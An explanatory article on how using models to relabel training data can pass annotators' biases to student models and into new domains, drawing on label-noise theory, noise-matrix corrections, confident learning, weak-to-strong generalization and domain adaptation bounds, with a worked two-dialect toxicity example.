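# How Machine Relabeling of Training Data Carries Annotator Bias into New Domains

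## How machine raters label training data, and what annotator bias is

Machine relabeling means using a trained model, instead of people, to label the data that another model learns from. A label is a judgment attached to a training record, such as that a comment is offensive, that one answer is better than another, or that a web page is worth keeping. People can label only so many records by hand, so developers often have them label a small sample, train a model to imitate their judgments, and use that model to label the rest.

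The model that assigns the labels is the rater, and the model that trains on them is the student. Researchers call the rater's output pseudo-labels when they want to distinguish it from human labels. Many of the labels are value labels, which record a view of what is good or acceptable, and no laboratory test can settle who was right about those. Whoever labeled the first sample had habits, such as a low tolerance for swearing or a preference for long answers, and the rater may learn those habits along with the task.

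### One pipeline from start to finish

An early example comes from Wikipedia. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) set out to measure personal attacks among the 63 million comments on the site's English discussion pages. Crowdworkers labeled 115,737 of them, with at least ten people judging whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. The team tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Only 0.9% of comments in a random sample were attacks, so the team took most of its comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others. Of the comments from those users, 16.9% were attacks.

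The rater was a simple classifier that works from short sequences of characters. It predicted the crowd's verdict about as well as the pooled judgments of three crowdworkers, and the team then used it to score all 63 million comments.

Wulczyn and colleagues wanted those scores for research on harassment and did not train a student on them. That last step appears in *Dolma* (2024), an open collection of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for training language models. Its builders trained two small classifiers, one for hate and one for "NSFW" content, on the Jigsaw Toxic Comments, a public set of Wikipedia comments with human labels. They ran both over sentences from Common Crawl, an archive of the public web, and deleted every sentence that scored above a threshold. Then they trained a language model, OLMo-1B, on the finished collection. The filters removed 5.5–7.3% of the text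 at a threshold of 0.4 and 29.1–34.9% at 0.0004. Small test models generally did better on benchmarks with the lower threshold, but the team chose 0.4 to keep enough text.

People judged Wikipedia comments, and two classifiers trained on those judgments helped decide which sentences from the web went into a language model's training data. Wikipedia comments are the source domain, the kind of text the classifiers learned from, and web pages are the target domain, the kind they later labeled. The builders also ran the same classifiers on Reddit posts.

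### Class labels, preferences and keep-or-drop scores

The simplest kind of record pairs a text with a category. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about why some nationality is lazy. Under the scheme in *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the record might give the intent as "Risky", the category as "Prejudice and Discrimination" and the safety as "Unsafe". DT-Guard is a guardrail, a model that screens what users type and what a chatbot answers. To train it, the team gathered 1,918,565 records that already had safety labels and relabeled them all with a large language model, GLM-5.1. They kept a record if the new label matched the old one. If the labels differed, GLM-5.1 made three more attempts. When all three attempts agreed, human experts accepted or rejected the new label; otherwise, the record became "Borderline". After further balancing, 811,897 records went into training.

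The experts therefore reviewed only contested records. If the original annotators and GLM-5.1 shared a bias, their labels matched and the record was accepted without further human review. "Borderline" marks cases where GLM-5.1's own labels were inconsistent, which are not necessarily the cases where people disagree.

A preference record compares two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions can change and that it is worth checking the latest sources. The person comparing the answers preferred the second. The record includes the question, both answers and the winner, but not the reason for the choice, so we can't tell whether the person rewarded accuracy, caution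 or length.

A reward model is a rater that learns from many such pairs to give each answer a score. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

A gap of zero between two answers' scores means each is equally likely to be chosen, and a gap of 2 means the higher-scoring answer is chosen about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. The trained reward model then scores new answers from a chatbot, called the student, which learns to produce whatever scores well.

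A language model can also choose the winner in place of a person, which is known as AI feedback. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined human and AI labels. Human annotators produced "gold" labels. Language models then labeled other pairs after seeing similar gold examples in their prompt, and a reward model was trained on these "silver" labels. This first stage yielded roughly a million pairs. The second stage covered tens of millions more without human annotation, and pairs on which the reward model was confident enough were kept without further checking. The final training set had 26 million pairs. An eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on it beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks, so the machine labeling was clearly useful. However, any bias in the gold labels could also have spread to the other 25 million or so pairs.

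Scores are used to filter the documents for a language model's pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns from raw text. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes the common method. A large language model scores a sample of web pages for educational value, typically from 0 to 5. A much smaller model learns to reproduce those scores and then rates the whole corpus, because using the large model for this would cost too much. In a made-up example, a page on why tides rise gets a 4 and a forum thread about a slipping bicycle chain gets a 1, so a cutoff of 3 keeps only the first. The language model being pretrained sees only the remaining pages, without their scores.

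In this recipe, the first labeler is a model. People influence its labels indirectly, through the scoring instructions and whatever human judgments shaped the large model's training. Developers have also used the recipe in languages other than English. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) applies it to Portuguese, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to score both educational quality and toxicity. *From Data to Device* (2026) applies it to German, where the higher-scoring text improved training efficiency and the resulting model.

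### Why developers do it, and how common it is

Developers use models to label training data mostly because models are cheaper than people. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of one piece of human preference data at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of AI feedback at less than a cent. At those rates, a single judgment on each of the 26 million pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2 would cost at least $26 million from people and under $260,000 from a model. Models are also faster, and they keep getting better at labeling while the cost of human labor stays about the same.

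Developers' publications give only partial evidence of how common machine labeling is. Lambert calls AI feedback a default method in post-training, the phase after pretraining in which a model learns to answer questions and behave well, though companies still treat good human data as a major advantage. For pretraining, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a quality classifier that scored every document in an eight-trillion-token web pool. *propella-1* (2026) accompanies a public release of more than three billion machine annotations of documents. The largest companies disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of text, filtered for quality and safety. It lists classifiers among the tools that may screen out illegal material but does not explain whose judgments those classifiers learned.

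Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between the two sources is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while machine-made preference data is low-noise and high-bias. This is useful, but "low-bias" is a generous description of human labels in general, because their bias depends on who does the labeling.

### Random error, annotator bias and label variation

A label can look wrong because of random error, where someone made a mistake, annotator bias, where one person consistently judges differently from most people, or label variation, where people really do see the matter differently. All three look the same in a spreadsheet. The ten judgments per comment in Wulczyn and colleagues' data had an agreement score of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, but that score alone doesn't show which of the three caused the disagreement.

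Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, pull them apart with a tool from survey research. They treat a label as a reading from an imperfect instrument. For annotator $i$ judging item $j$ on occasion $t$, the reading is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is error caused by the item's difficulty or ambiguity, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's stable tendency and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is temporary noise. For yes-or-no labels, the sum is a value on a hidden scale that sets the probability of each answer. If an annotator knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is but marks the claim false once when tired, the error is part of $\sigma$. An error is part of $\rho$ if, for example, an annotator without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and fractures as false every time.

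Value labels need one more term. One annotator might call the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive on both occasions while another calls it harmless on both, and neither has made a mistake by their own standards. Chew and colleagues represent this label variation by replacing the single truth $\mu_j$ with a personal one, $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is how far annotator $i$'s considered reading of the item departs from the shared one.

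In this decomposition, averaging over enough annotators shrinks $\sigma$ toward zero. The item's own difficulty $\beta_j$ remains because it affects everyone. The personal terms $\rho$ and $\delta$ cancel only if the annotators in the pool are biased in different directions. If they are biased in the same direction, the average converges to the pool's shared bias, and adding more annotators from that pool only makes the estimate of that bias more precise.

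Suppose 30% of a product's relevant population would call a comment offensive, but the annotators come from a stricter group in which 70% would. With ten annotators, a majority of at least six marks the comment offensive about 85% of the time. With a hundred, a majority almost always does. Within the wider population, this disagreement is label variation. It becomes annotator bias when a developer recruits from one part of that population and stores the majority vote, because the labels then reflect a consistent tendency of these particular labelers that differs from what the relevant population would say. Identifying annotator bias therefore requires choosing a relevant population for comparison, which is also partly a value judgment.

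Soft labels partly address this problem by recording the share of annotators who chose each answer, instead of only the majority's answer. If seven of ten people called a comment an attack, its label becomes 0.7 for attack and 0.3 for not an attack. Wulczyn and colleagues found that classifiers trained on these shares were better even at predicting the majority's verdict. But a soft label can only record disagreement among the people who annotated the data. In the example above, the label would be 0.7, although the population's figure is 0.3.

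To see how much these components matter in real labels, Chew and colleagues applied the model to a dataset in which four annotators judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second follows from the first. Two months later, the same four reviewed all the labels and the written reasons for them, without knowing who had written which. When the consensus counted as the truth, error varied most from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale, against 0.30 between annotators). When each annotator's own later verdict counted as the truth, the pattern reversed, with 0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators. Some pairs of annotators also consistently accepted each other's reasoning more than other pairs did. Chew and colleagues read this as mostly stable human variation, but grant that two people may agree because they share a shortcut. Four annotators is also a small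 sample for measuring how much people differ. Still, what looked like noise around one right answer was largely systematic, so a model can learn it.

### When a model learns the annotators

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether models learn it. They used three datasets of examples written by crowdworkers: OpenBookQA (science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MNLI (the same sentence-pair task as above). A few workers wrote most of the examples, and one wrote 24% of those in OpenBookQA.

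In the main experiment, the team trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, on examples from some annotators and tested it on examples from five others who were not in the training data. They compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower in all five trials. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, ranging from a 9.5-point loss to a 6.5-point gain on CommonsenseQA, with wide error margins, and from a 4.6-point loss to a 2.5-point gain on MNLI.

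To test whether the absent annotators had simply written harder questions, the team held out one prolific annotator at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points on both question-answering datasets, which should not happen if the questions were just hard. On MNLI, which has over 400,000 examples, accuracy barely changed. The model could often identify who had written a question, especially in CommonsenseQA. So a model can learn the annotators' habits instead of the task, and the risk looks greatest when the dataset is small and a few people wrote most of it.

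This result does not carry over directly to relabeling. These annotators wrote the examples as well as labeling them, so the model could rely on a person's phrasing. In most relabeling pipelines, the first labelers judge text that somebody else wrote, so the only trace of them a model can learn is how they assign labels based on features of the text.

A shortcut based on phrasing should be useless in a new domain that lacks the phrasing, but a judging habit can apply wherever its trigger appears. If the first labelers marked every swear word as offensive regardless of tone, a rater that learned this rule will also flag friendly swearing in song lyrics that the labelers never read. *Dolma* acknowledges that existing toxicity detectors have discriminated against minority groups.

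But the habit could also fail to reach the student. The rater might never learn it if only a few labelers had it or if it showed up in too few examples. The new texts might not contain what triggers it. The student might also get enough evidence from other sources to override the bad labels. When, then, does a habit of the first labelers reach a student working on texts those labelers never saw?

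## What label-noise theory says about biased raters

Rater bias is easiest to analyze when the rater and the student see the same kind of text, because then only the labels can be wrong. Statisticians call this label noise and have studied it since the 1980s. They ask how close a classifier trained with some wrong labels can come to the one it would have been if all the labels were correct.

For value labels, we can use the answer of a person drawn at random from the relevant population as a substitute for the "correct" label. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that this person calls text $x$ offensive. A classifier that flags $x$ whenever $h(x)$ is above one half agrees with as many people as possible. The flip rate of a machine label, measured against the random person's answer, includes both the first annotators' bias and the machine rater's failures to imitate them.

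### Three models of label noise

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) sorts noise models by what determines a label's chance of flipping. Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance of flipping. Under class-dependent noise, labels on offensive texts flip at a different rate from labels on harmless texts, as with a cautious rater that misses few insults but raises many false alarms. Under text-dependent noise, the rates also vary with the text. Modeling annotator bias usually requires text-dependent noise because features of a text, such as a swear word or a dialect, trigger a rater's habits.

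Uniform noise does surprisingly little damage. Let $e$ be the flip rate and $m(x)$ the probability that the machine label for $x$ is "offensive". Then

$$m(x) = h(x)(1-e) + (1-h(x))\,e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m(x) - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(h(x) - \tfrac12\right)$$

If $e$ is below one half, the factor $1-2e$ is positive, so $m(x)$ is above one half exactly when $h(x)$ is. With $e = 0.2$, a text that 70% of people find offensive is labeled offensive 62% of the time. A student trained on enough such labels makes the same decisions as one trained on human labels.

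Flipped labels weaken the signal, so detecting it takes more data. In Zhu and colleagues' bounds, matching a given guarantee at a flip rate of $e$ takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, or roughly six times as many when $e$ is 0.3. The extra labels are still cheap at the prices Lambert gives for human and machine labeling. Zhu and colleagues also trained a simple image classifier on noisy labels as if every label were right, using features that a network had learned without labels. The classifier achieved the best result up to then on CIFAR-N, a benchmark for learning from noisy labels.

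The student model must be flexible enough to learn from noisy labels. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, point out that even mild uniform noise can make a simple linear model perform little better than guessing.

The derivation works for one text at a time, so $e$ can vary between texts as long as it stays below one half and is the same for both human answers. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) discusses this case and also bounds the damage when the flips depend on the label too, with a bound that grows with the amount of noise. Lasting harm comes from errors that favor one label, so a rater could be very unreliable on sarcasm without changing the student's decisions, provided it is equally likely to flip either human answer.

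### One rater, two dialects

Suppose the rater misses a share $a$ of the texts a person would call offensive, and raises a false alarm on a share $b$ of those a person would call harmless. The machine label is "offensive" if the person would say so and the rater doesn't miss it, or if the person wouldn't and the rater raises a false alarm:

$$m(x) = h(x)(1-a) + (1-h(x))\,b$$

A student that fits the rater perfectly flags a text when $m(x)$ passes one half. Solving for $h(x)$ gives the share of people who must find the text offensive before the student flags it:

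$$h(x) > \frac{\tfrac12 - b}{1 - a - b}$$

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved this for class-dependent noise with $a + b < 1$ in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). The result also holds within any group of texts that share the same two rates.

A hypothetical rater labels comments in a standard dialect and a minority dialect. It misses 10% of offensive comments in both ($a = 0.10$), but it wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments in the standard dialect ($b = 0.05$) and 35% in the minority dialect ($b = 0.35$). In the standard dialect, the student's threshold is $0.45/0.85$, or about 0.53, which is close to a human majority. In the minority dialect, it is $0.15/0.55$, or about 0.27. The student therefore flags a minority-dialect comment that 30% of people find offensive, but passes a standard-dialect comment that 50% find offensive.

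The example simplifies in two ways. A real rater usually gives the same text the same label every time, so its flip rates are averages over many texts that look alike to the student. The example also uses the same rates for mild and harsh remarks, whereas a real rater probably errs more on borderline ones.

If both dialects had the same rates, the machine labels would rank the texts correctly, since $m$ rises steadily with $h$, and a developer would only need to correct the cutoff. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) relies on this property to sort particle data in astronomy. But different rates break the ranking across dialects. The minority comment with $h = 0.30$ has $m = 0.515$, which is higher than the $m = 0.475$ of the standard comment with $h = 0.50$. To match a human majority, a developer would need separate cutoffs on $m$, 0.475 for the standard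 dialect and 0.625 for the minority dialect.

Zhu and colleagues measure how much a noisy label reveals about the right decision. For two classes, their "relative signal strength" is the ratio $(m - \tfrac12)/(h - \tfrac12)$, or zero where that ratio is negative. It is zero for every minority comment with $h$ between 0.27 and 0.50, because the student and the human majority disagree on those comments. If comments with zero or very weak signal make up 3% of the data, the paper's theorems imply that no method using only the machine labels can guarantee less than 1.5 percentage points of extra error in the worst case, however many labels it gets. Training as if the labels were correct already guarantees about 3 points, given enough data. A better training method can therefore gain little, and a developer who wants to remove the bias needs information from outside the machine labels.

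### Correcting the labels with a noise matrix

The most useful outside information is the flip rates themselves. Natarajan and colleagues use them to change the loss, the penalty that training tries to make small. Let $L_{\text{off}}$ be the student's penalty on a text if the right label is "offensive", and $L_{\text{harm}}$ its penalty if the right label is "harmless". When the rater's label is "harmless", the corrected penalty is

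$$\frac{(1-a)\,L_{\text{harm}} - b\,L_{\text{off}}}{1-a-b}$$

and when it is "offensive", the penalty is the same with the two losses and the two rates swapped. Averaged over the flips, the result equals the penalty under the human label. In the minority dialect, each "harmless" label counts as 1.64 harmless labels minus 0.64 of an offensive one, which makes up for all the harmless comments that the rater flagged. A developer can get the same decisions by leaving the labels alone and moving the cutoff on $m$ from one half to $(1-a+b)/2$. That formula gives the 0.475 and 0.625 above. On an artificial dataset, Natarajan and colleagues' methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

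Patrini and colleagues extend the idea to any number of classes by putting the flip rates into a noise matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that human label $i$ becomes machine label $j$. With "harmless" first, the matrix for the minority dialect is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & 0.35 \\ 0.10 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their "backward" correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of $T$. Their "forward" correction passes the student's prediction of the human label through $T$ and compares the result with the machine label. The student's own prediction then converges to $h$, although training uses no human labels. In their experiments on images and film reviews, the forward version did better, partly because it avoids inverting $T$.

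Both corrections use one matrix for all texts. If 90% of harmless comments are in the standard dialect and 10% in the minority dialect, a developer who measures false alarms over both dialects together finds $b = 0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.35 = 0.08$. The corrected cutoff on $m$ is then 0.49, and the student's thresholds change as follows.

| Dialect | False-alarm rate | Threshold without correction | Threshold with pooled rate of 0.08 | Threshold with the dialect's own rate |
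|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Minority | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The pooled correction leaves speakers of the minority dialect slightly worse off. Overall, the rater's miss rate (0.10) is higher than its false-alarm rate (0.08), so the correction lowers the cutoff for everyone, including these speakers, whom the rater already flags far too often. The pooled rates also depend on the mix of texts, so they would be wrong for a collection with a different mix.

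### When the flip rates can be found

Patrini and colleagues estimate the matrix without human labels, but they need a "perfect example" of each class, a text whose human label is certain. If nobody would call a text offensive, then $h = 0$ and $m = b$, so the false-alarm rate is the rate at which the rater flags texts like it. Their method also needs a model that predicts the machine labels accurately, and they call this estimation step the bottleneck.

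In the two-dialect example, the result depends on which perfect example the developer chooses. A developer who looks for one among the comments that the rater flags least often will find a standard-dialect comment and conclude that $b = 0.05$ everywhere. The minority threshold then falls to about 0.23, which is further from one half than it would be without any correction.

Without perfect examples, the problem generally has no solution. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) assumes that flips depend only on the class and that the developer knows what share of texts is truly offensive. Suppose this share is 20% and the rater flags 26%. Rates of $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.10$ fit those figures, and so do $a = 0.30$ and $b = 0.15$. The right cutoff on $m$ is 0.50 for the first pair and 0.425 for the second, so a text with $m =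 0.45$ is harmless under the first and offensive under the second. If every text has an $m$ between 0.15 and 0.70, both pairs fit the machine labels perfectly, and collecting more of these labels doesn't help.

Bakshi and Maity found one exception, a task with two equally common classes. There, the right cutoff $(1-a+b)/2$ equals the share of texts that the rater flags, which a developer can find by counting. Offensive text is rarely that common, as Wulczyn and colleagues' random sample of Wikipedia comments showed.

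Flips that depend on the text are even harder to handle because each text has its own matrix. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that the machine labels alone do not determine these matrices. They assume that similar items have similar matrices, and their method beat earlier ones on four artificial and two real datasets. For the two dialects, this assumption would help only if the model placed comments in the same dialect closer together than comments in different ones.

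A few human labels could make it possible to determine the matrices. *InstanT* (2023) argues that more than three correctly labeled examples per class are enough, under conditions that include an invertible noise matrix. This claim is about what is possible in principle, and three labels can't show by themselves whether a false-alarm rate is 0.05 or 0.35.

### Why error detectors miss consistent bias

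Another approach is to find individual labels that seem wrong and remove them. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) introduced and released as the software package cleanlab. It trains a model on part of the noisy data, predicts the labels of the rest, and repeats this with different parts until every item has a prediction from a model that was not trained on its label. It then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average predicted probability of that class among items with that label. If an item has the label "offensive" but its predicted probability of "harmless" reaches the threshold for "harmless", the method counts it as a likely error. If an item reaches several thresholds, the method uses the most probable of those classes. The developer then removes the likely errors and trains again.

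This approach can work well. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 missile images in ImageNet, a large photo collection, were labeled with the broader term "projectile", and their method beat seven others on a standard image benchmark. But they assume that the chance of a label being wrong depends only on the item's true class, and the dialect example shows what can happen when that assumption fails.

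Suppose 5% of comments are plainly offensive ($h = 1$), the rest are plainly harmless ($h = 0$), and the model predicts the rater's labels perfectly. The threshold for "harmless" is then about 0.92. A false alarm in the standard dialect has a predicted "harmless" probability of 0.95, so the method catches it. A false alarm in the minority dialect has a probability of only 0.65, because the model has learned that the rater often flags such comments, so the method misses it. Cleaning the data this way would remove the false alarms in the standard dialect, which had few, and leave all of those in the minority dialect.

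Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. Segmentation means marking which pixels belong to an object. The team took 30,000 photographs of faces with existing outlines, left the men's outlines unchanged and shrank a chosen share of the women's. They then measured the rate of suspected label errors with a version of confident learning. For men, the rate stayed around 3%. For women, it was 3.1% when no outlines had been shrunk, 9.3% when a quarter had been and 15.0% when half had been.

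When the team shrank every woman's outline, the signal from the direction of the errors weakened from −6.1% at half corruption to −2.9%, because the model had learned to draw women's outlines too small. Meanwhile, the real gap in accuracy between men and women had grown from 5.5 to 21.0 points. Testing against the biased outlines was also misleading. As corruption rose from half to three quarters, the apparent gap shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 points while the real gap grew to 17.0.

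When half the outlines are corrupted, a detector can pick up the conflict between the correct and wrong ones, but when all are corrupted, there is no such conflict to find. Machine relabeling looks more like full corruption, since a rater applies the same learned rule to every text it labels. A high rate of suspected errors doesn't prove bias. On photographs of skin lesions, the rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the team changed any labels, which they attributed to existing differences in image difficulty or annotation style.

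### Why more machine labels don't remove the bias

Machine labels are cheap, so a developer might hope to make up for their faults with quantity. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, who trained small classifiers on a language model's labels, split the student's error to explain why this fails. Let $P$ be the distribution of human labels for each text, $P_S$ that of the rater's labels, and $\hat P$ the student's prediction. With $KL$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the expected error is approximately

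$$\mathbb{E}\left[KL(P \,\|\, \hat P)\right] \approx \underbrace{KL(P \,\|\, P_S)}_{\text{rater error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[KL(P_S \,\|\, \hat P)\right]}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Estimation error arises because the student is trained on a limited sample of the rater's labels. More labels reduce this error but do not change rater error.

The minority comments with $h = 0.30$ and $m = 0.515$ have a rater error of about 0.095. If the student estimates label frequency directly from $n$ machine labels for such comments, the estimation error is roughly $1/(2n)$. The total error is then about 0.100 with a hundred machine labels and about 0.095 with ten thousand. A hundred human labels would give a total of about 0.005, lower than any number of machine labels could achieve. But for standard-dialect comments with the same $h$, the rater error is below 0.0001, so machine labels are almost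 as good as human ones, and they are much cheaper.

### Which errors a student copies and which it corrects

Students sometimes outperform their raters, although the split seems to imply that they can at best match them. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trace this finding to an experiment that Burns and colleagues published in 2023. Burns's team trained GPT-2, a small language model, on correct labels for a task, used it to label examples, and trained the far larger GPT-4 on them. In some settings, GPT-4 then outperformed GPT-2. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. It is compatible with the split, which is only approximate and treats every departure from the rater as an error, even though some departures may bring the student closer to the correct labels.

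The dialect example contains such a case. The rater flags about 38% of the minority comments that only 5% of people find offensive. The student flags none of these, because 38% is below one half. The rater flags 52% of those that 30% of people find offensive, so the student flags all of them. The student therefore corrects the rater's errors on clearly harmless comments but adds to them on borderline ones.

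This assumes that the student can't learn a pattern in the false alarms. Suppose instead that they all come from one word, which the rater always flags and which appears in 35% of harmless minority comments. The rater's false-alarm rate is the same as before, but the student can now learn the pattern and copies every false alarm.

Most of the theory concerns errors that look random. Moniri and Hassani study a student model that learns from the labels of a rater, which they call the teacher. Both fit a linear formula with a penalty on large coefficients, which keeps a model from fitting noise. If the teacher's penalty is too weak, the teacher has fit noise in its own training labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove some of it. If the teacher's penalty is at or above the best value, a student with the same type of penalty can never beat it. A student with a type of penalty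 better suited to the task can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher. In a separate analysis of small neural networks, the student learns easy, task-specific features from the teacher and keeps harder ones from its own earlier training.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, reach a similar result for models that learn one example at a time. They divide the student's error into a mismatch between what the teacher and student can represent, noise that the teacher passes on, and error from the student's own training. A student with spare capacity can filter out much of the teacher's noise and approach what the teacher would have learned from unlimited data.

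Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, bound the student's error for a broad family of losses:

$$\text{student error} \le \text{teacher error} - \text{misfit} + \epsilon$$

Misfit is the average disagreement between student and teacher. So disagreeing with the teacher helps, as long as the remainder $\epsilon$ is small. The remainder is zero when the student's prediction equals the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that student. As with a pool of annotators, averaging cancels random differences between teachers, but not a bias they all learned from the same people.

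This limits what weak-to-strong results can show about annotator bias. Moniri and Hassani, and Wu and colleagues, both study linear models in which the teacher's training labels are the truth plus random noise. In the 2023 experiment, the teacher's training labels were correct. The students in these studies overcame their teachers' limited ability or imperfect training, but none had to overcome systematic bias in the human labels.

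Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, allow the rater to make any kind of error, including a consistent bias. They study squared error and students that learn by a linear rule. In the simplest case, the student has a fixed set of features and finds the closest match to the rater's labels that those features permit. The rater's error $e$ then splits into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student's features can express and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that they can't:

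$$\text{rater's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

Here $A$ is the error the student would make with perfect labels. The student inherits all of $e_{\text{in}}$ and filters out all of $e_{\text{out}}$, so it is more accurate than the rater when $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is larger than $A$. Li and Cai give an example in which the raters' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A rater's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how good the student will be.

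By this account, the biases that matter most here are the easiest to inherit. A large language model can readily represent whether a comment contains a swear word or is written in a particular dialect, so a bias triggered by either belongs to $e_{\text{in}}$. A more capable student might copy such a bias more faithfully than one that can't tell the dialects apart. The theorem doesn't cover full retraining of a neural network, so this prediction still needs to be tested on language models.

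Li and Cai also prove that a developer can't always tell from unlabeled text whether the student will improve on its rater. They construct two situations that differ only in the true answers, with the same texts, machine labels and trained students. In one, a student trained on a certain rater's labels has an error 1 higher than the rater's, and in the other its error is 3 lower. A developer can distinguish the two situations with correct labels for some of the texts. To choose the best mix of several raters, a developer has to estimate at most one fewer unknown quantity than there are raters, so two raters require only one estimate, regardless of the student's size.

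## What theory predicts when a rater labels text from a new domain

The flip rates in the previous section are for a rater labeling the kind of text it was trained on. Relabeling usually applies the rater to a different kind of text. *Dolma*, for example, ran classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments over web pages and Reddit posts. Even if the rater stays the same, it can make errors more often in a new domain, and labels that were right in the old domain can be wrong in the new one.

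### Three kinds of domain shift

The most familiar kind of shift, called covariate shift, is a change in the texts but not in what the labels mean. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on a person's work email and then used on their private email. The person's idea of spam hasn't changed, but private messages look so different that the filter may mistake many of them for spam.

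In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes. In the Wikipedia study, 16.9% of comments by blocked users were attacks, against 0.9% of a random sample. Suppose a rater misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments in both sets. Among the blocked users' comments, 79% of the rater's flags are correct. In the random sample, only 14% are, because harmless comments outnumber attacks by more than a hundred to one. A student trained on the flagged comments would therefore see mostly correct examples of attacks in the first set and mostly incorrect ones in the second, even though the rater's flip rates are the same.

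Concept shift occurs when people in the new domain judge the same text by a different rule. Players in a competitive game's chat may take "you're trash, uninstall" as banter, while members of a help forum for beginners find it offensive. Each group is right about its own community. If a developer uses a rater from the help forum to label the game chat, the correct label changes because the relevant population has changed.

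Concept shift matters most for value labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (*A theory of learning from different domains*, 2009) expect parts of speech and positive or negative sentiment to stay largely stable across domains, since they depend on general properties of language. Offensiveness depends much more on who is speaking and who is listening. Yet a lot of theory assumes that the labeling rule stays the same. Redko and colleagues define domain adaptation, the field that studies these problems, as the case where the texts change but the task doesn't. Some of the guarantees in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) also hold only if people label the same text the same way in both domains.

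### A bound on the error in the new domain

Ben-David and colleagues don't make that assumption, so their result is a good place to look for the effect of each shift. Let $\varepsilon_S(g)$ be the share of source texts on which a rater $g$ disagrees with the people concerned, and $\varepsilon_T(g)$ the same share in the target domain. Then

$$\varepsilon_T(g) \le \varepsilon_S(g) + \tfrac12 D + \lambda$$

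The source error $\varepsilon_S(g)$ is what a developer measures on held-out labels from the first annotators.

The divergence $D$ measures how different the source and target texts are, relative to the type of classifier in use. Any two classifiers of that type disagree with each other on some share of the source texts and some share of the target texts. $D$ is twice the largest difference between those shares that any pair can produce. A developer can estimate $D$ without labels, roughly by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. The easier they are to tell apart, the larger the divergence. Estimating $D$ from a finite sample adds another term to the bound, and that term shrinks toward zero as the developer collects more unlabeled text.

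The last term, $\lambda$, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of the rater's type achieves. Let $g^*$ be the classifier that achieves it.

The proof starts from the fact that if the rater disagrees with the target population about a text, at least one of them disagrees with $g^*$. The target error is therefore at most $\varepsilon_T(g^*)$ plus the rate at which the rater and $g^*$ disagree on target texts. By the definition of $D$, that rate is at most $\tfrac12 D$ higher than their disagreement rate on source texts, which is at most $\varepsilon_S(g) + \varepsilon_S(g^*)$. Adding these terms gives the bound.

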